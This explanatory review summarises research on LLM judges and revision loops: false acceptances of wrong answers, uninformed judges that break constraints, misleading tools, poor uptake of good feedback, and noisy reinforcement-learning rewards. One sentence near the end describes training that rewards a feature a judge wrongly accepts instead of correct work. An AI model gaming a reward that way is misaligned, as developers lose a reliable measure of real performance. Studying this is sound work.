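GPT-4 harmed its own revision loop mainly by rejecting correct solutions. More recent models have shown the opposite fault on medical images, accepting wrong answers. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small open models answered questions about scans and other medical images, then judged the answers in a new session. On average, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers.

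The judges were even more likely to accept their own errors. Each judge read wrong answers from all six models without knowing which model had written them. After allowing for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds that a judge accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. A judge that accepts 60% of other models' errors would accept about 78% of its own at the low end of that range and 93% at the high end. This fits the results for worked solutions, where models also gained least from judging themselves.

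Part of the cause seems to be how the models read the image. When they answered the questions again without seeing their first answers, they repeated the original error or made a compatible one 79% of the time. Asking the same model again is therefore a weak check, even when its first answer is hidden.

Jin and colleagues then ran a five-round loop in which the solver read the judge's verdict and explanation. A wrong answer passes if the judge accepts it in any round, so false acceptances accumulate. By the end, the judges had accepted 87.7% of the initially wrong answers at least once while they were still wrong. The loop corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of them, depending on the question set.

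Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Corrections to the 59 or so wrong answers in every 100 added between 1 and 3.5 points, so the loop must also have changed roughly 4 to 6 answers per 100 from right to wrong. The revision prompt may have contributed, because it includes the verdict but always ends with a request for "a corrected answer". If the solver received this prompt after an acceptance, the request could have led it to change an answer that the judge had approved.

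Five models accepted wrong answers as correct 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical image questions than on general image questions. Jin and colleagues also caution that a version of the test run on two of the datasets does not prove that every feedback loop lowers accuracy.

They reduced the false acceptances with a method called MirageCheck, which rechecks accepted answers in three steps:

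1. The model answers again without seeing the first answer, and turns any disagreement into a neutral question about the image.
2. In a new session, it sees only the image and this question, and records what it observes.
3. It reads the observation with both answers in random order and picks the one that the observation supports. The first answer stays accepted only if the model picks it.

In the five-round loop, MirageCheck cut the share of initially wrong answers that the judge ever accepted from 87.7% to 42.7%. Final accuracy was 41.3%, almost the same as at the start. Better verdicts prevented the average decline but did not help the solvers find many more right answers. The method needs about nine model calls per answer.

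### Feedback from a judge that lacks information

A judge can also mislead a solver because it cannot see the requirements the solution had to meet. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested this on three tasks. IFEval requires responses to meet constraints such as a set length or format, HaluEval QA asks factual questions based on a source text, and GSM8K contains arithmetic problems.

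The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw either everything relevant or only part of it. The judge with partial information, called uninformed here, did not see the task on IFEval and GSM8K, and on HaluEval it saw the question and the answer but not the source. In one control, the solver received only an instruction to revise, without a judge's report. In another, it received an exact report from a program. On IFEval this report listed the failed constraints, and on the other two tasks it showed only that the answer was wrong.

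| After one round | IFEval, constraints met | HaluEval, correct answers | GSM8K, correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Uninformed judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Instruction to revise only | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Exact report from a program | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, the uninformed judge's reports led the solver to fix 90 constraints and break 331. The instruction to revise led it to fix 98 and break 56. The reports therefore did not help the solver find real faults, and they made it break about six times as many constraints. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of the 331 broken constraints, and the solver broke the other 146 while changing something else.

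The loss grew as the loop continued. On a subset of 300 responses, the share of constraints met fell from 85% to 73% after one round, 71% after two and 68% after three.

Kumar and colleagues also tested a less extreme case than a judge that sees nothing of the task. When the judge saw the user's request without the detailed constraints, the share of constraints met still fell by 8 points. A judge can easily miss such constraints when a company puts its requirements in separate instructions that the judge does not receive.

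On GSM8K, the most damaging message was a bare instruction to revise, with no criticism. It led the solver to change 69 of its 265 correct solutions (26%) to wrong ones. The final accuracy implies that the solver also corrected about 11 of the 35 wrong ones (31%). At those rates, asking the solver to revise every solution raises accuracy only if fewer than about 55% are correct to begin with.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that revision works better on IFEval because the solver can reread the instruction and check each constraint, whereas it has nothing new to consult after finishing a calculation. They did not test this explanation, and a solver can always check a calculation by redoing it. The prompt to revise may also have implied that the solution contained a mistake, much as "Are you sure?" does.

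Showing the judge the problem did not always improve accuracy. Gemini's reports on GSM8K led to 23 repaired solutions and 29 broken ones. Only about a fifth of its complaints were right, partly because there were few wrong solutions to find. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini as the informed judge, accuracy rose by 5.7 points on GSM8K and 15.7 points on HaluEval. When Haiku lacked the information, accuracy fell on all three tasks, as it had with Gemini. The Haiku tests were exploratory, but two repeats gave the same pattern of gains and losses.

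Bad information from a tool causes similar harm. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave models a search tool or a calculator and controlled whether it returned the right information, nothing, or something misleading. They kept the prompt and the rest of the loop the same. The search questions came from HotpotQA, which requires facts from several pages. The score, out of 100, measures how closely an answer's words match the reference.

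| Model and task | Right information | No information | Misleading information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o, HotpotQA | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K with calculator (accuracy) | 83% | 52% | 14% |

GPT-4o could answer many of the questions from memory, but it did far worse with misleading pages than with none. When only the first result was misleading and later searches could return the right pages, Qwen2.5-7B recovered to 39.1. The worst damage therefore came from tools that kept returning bad information, because the model then had no reliable evidence to correct itself with.

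Prompting the model to be sceptical brought only modest gains. Repeating the query to verify a result often left the model relying on its own answer, which helps only if that answer is good. GPT-4o scored 52.7 without information, so it had a useful answer to fall back on. Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.9, so it would have failed on nearly all the questions even if it had learned to ignore every misleading page.

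### Good feedback that models fail to use

Models that readily follow bad feedback often don't make full use of good feedback. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave solvers nearly ideal help. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini used the correct answer, and a full solution where one existed, to explain the error without revealing the answer. The solver then tried again, up to ten times. The solvers included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning, and three Llama models.

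Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four rounds, then levelled off below the level the researchers calculated a solver could reach by using all the good feedback. On 2024 problems from AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics competition, even the best models stayed 15–25% below that level. Another model, o4-mini, sorted the two Claude models' remaining errors by cause. Depending on the task and model, it attributed 63% to 100% to the solver's failure to use clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its decisions in a sample.

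The researchers found little sign that overconfidence, familiarity with the topic or the number of reasoning steps explained the failures. Different models got stuck on different questions. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to one or two options, even after being told these were wrong. Making the solvers' output more random helped little by itself. Drawing 25 answers and discarding any that had already failed helped more, but accuracy still fell short of the target.

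Good feedback still helps models revise. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared how well a large and a small model revised flawed responses with and without feedback that described the problem. On naturally occurring examples, feedback raised the share of problems resolved from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one.

A model can accept false criticism and also fail to benefit from valid criticism, because abandoning an answer is easier than finding a better one. Suppose a model abandons half of its answers when told they are wrong, whether or not they are. Each right answer it abandons becomes a wrong one. If only 20% of its replacements for wrong answers are right, it loses 50% of its right answers and corrects only 10% of its wrong ones. The chemistry model Resonance-8B behaved this way when told that its predictions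 were wrong.

Whether the message states an answer also matters. A misleading message often supplies the wrong answer, so the model only has to accept it. Jiang and colleagues hid the right answer, so their solvers had to work it out from the explanation. By contrast, models in *Challenging the Evaluator* corrected most of their errors when the message asserted the right answer.

This doesn't explain why some models kept choosing an option when they had the information to rule it out. Selection may be part of the reason, since the questions left after several rounds are those on which the feedback has already failed. The loop revised only wrong answers, so we can't tell how often the same solvers would have abandoned right ones. A test that gave the same model true and false criticism, with equally detailed explanations, would distinguish a general tendency to keep answers despite criticism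 from difficulty with particular questions.

### Checkers outside the model

The most reliable remedy is to let something other than a language model decide whether a solution needs revision. A program can run a plan, substitute a value into an equation or check a graph colouring edge by edge. If the program makes no mistakes, it sends back every wrong solution and no correct one, so revision cannot lower accuracy.

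An exact verdict can help less than feedback that identifies the mistake. In Kumar and colleagues' experiment on GSM8K, the program reported only that an answer was wrong, and accuracy rose by 3.0 points. Claude Haiku's reports, which could identify the mistake, raised it by 5.7 points. A developer can combine the two by letting a program decide which solutions to revise and a model explain the errors. Jiang and colleagues did much the same with an answer key. Detailed explanations raised Llama 4 Maverick's final accuracy on AIME to 73.3%, which was 26.7 points higher than when the model was told only that its answer was wrong.

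Many practical checkers are less reliable than a program that checks a colouring. *Checking the Checkers* reviews 58 studies of automated checking, and the errors it describes depend on what the checker tests. Programs that compare a final answer with a key rarely accept a wrong one, but on mathematics they reject 7% to 14% of correct answers on average, often because the format differs, for example if the answer is "0.5" and the key has "1/2". Tests of computer code tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong solutions, because a faulty program can pass if no test covers the fault. When researchers made the tests for HumanEval 80 times more extensive, measured success rates fell by up to 19–29%.

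An answer key also exists only if someone already knows the answer. For new problems without exact rules, a fallible judge is often the only check available. Counting how many solutions revision fixes and how many it spoils on similar problems with known answers would show whether revision is worth using.

### Verdicts as training rewards

Developers also use verdicts to train solvers by reinforcement learning. In a common method, the solver writes several solutions to each problem, and each solution gets a reward of 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 otherwise. Training then makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. A wrong verdict during training can influence how the solver handles later problems, whereas one in a revision loop affects a single answer.

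A correct solution earns a reward with probability TPR, and a wrong one with probability 1 − TNR. The average advantage of being correct is therefore

TPR − (1 − TNR) = TPR + TNR − 1

which is Youden's J again. The lower it is, the weaker the signal, and if it is negative, the rewards favour wrong solutions.

This calculation assumes that errors depend only on whether the solution is correct and are otherwise random. Experiments with artificial errors of this kind mostly agree with it. In one experiment that *Checking the Checkers* cites, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which gives a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH500, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were right.

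Errors do more harm with other models and settings. Llama-3.1-8B's training collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong, an error rate that gives a J of 0.4 and in theory only slows learning. The type of error can also matter at the same J. In a programming experiment with a J of 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors.

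Real checkers' errors are often systematic. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct, and many of these had been rejected because of their language, format or notation. Correcting such false rejections during training raised a model's final score from 51.8 to 54.5. False acceptances can do more damage. If a judge wrongly accepts solutions with some feature that the solver can learn to produce, training may reward that feature instead of correct work, and accuracy can stall or collapse.

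A judge's error rates can also change as the solver improves. One judge that Zhou and colleagues tested on mathematics had a TNR of 68% with a weak solver and 17% with a strong one. If its TPR were 85% in both cases, J would fall from 0.53 to 0.02, and the rewards would become almost useless. Those figures compare two different solvers, not one solver during training, but *Checking the Checkers* also cites a step-scoring model that became less accurate as training went on. A judge that works well at the start may therefore need replacing later, and developers can check for this by regularly measuring its TPR and TNR on the solver's latest work.
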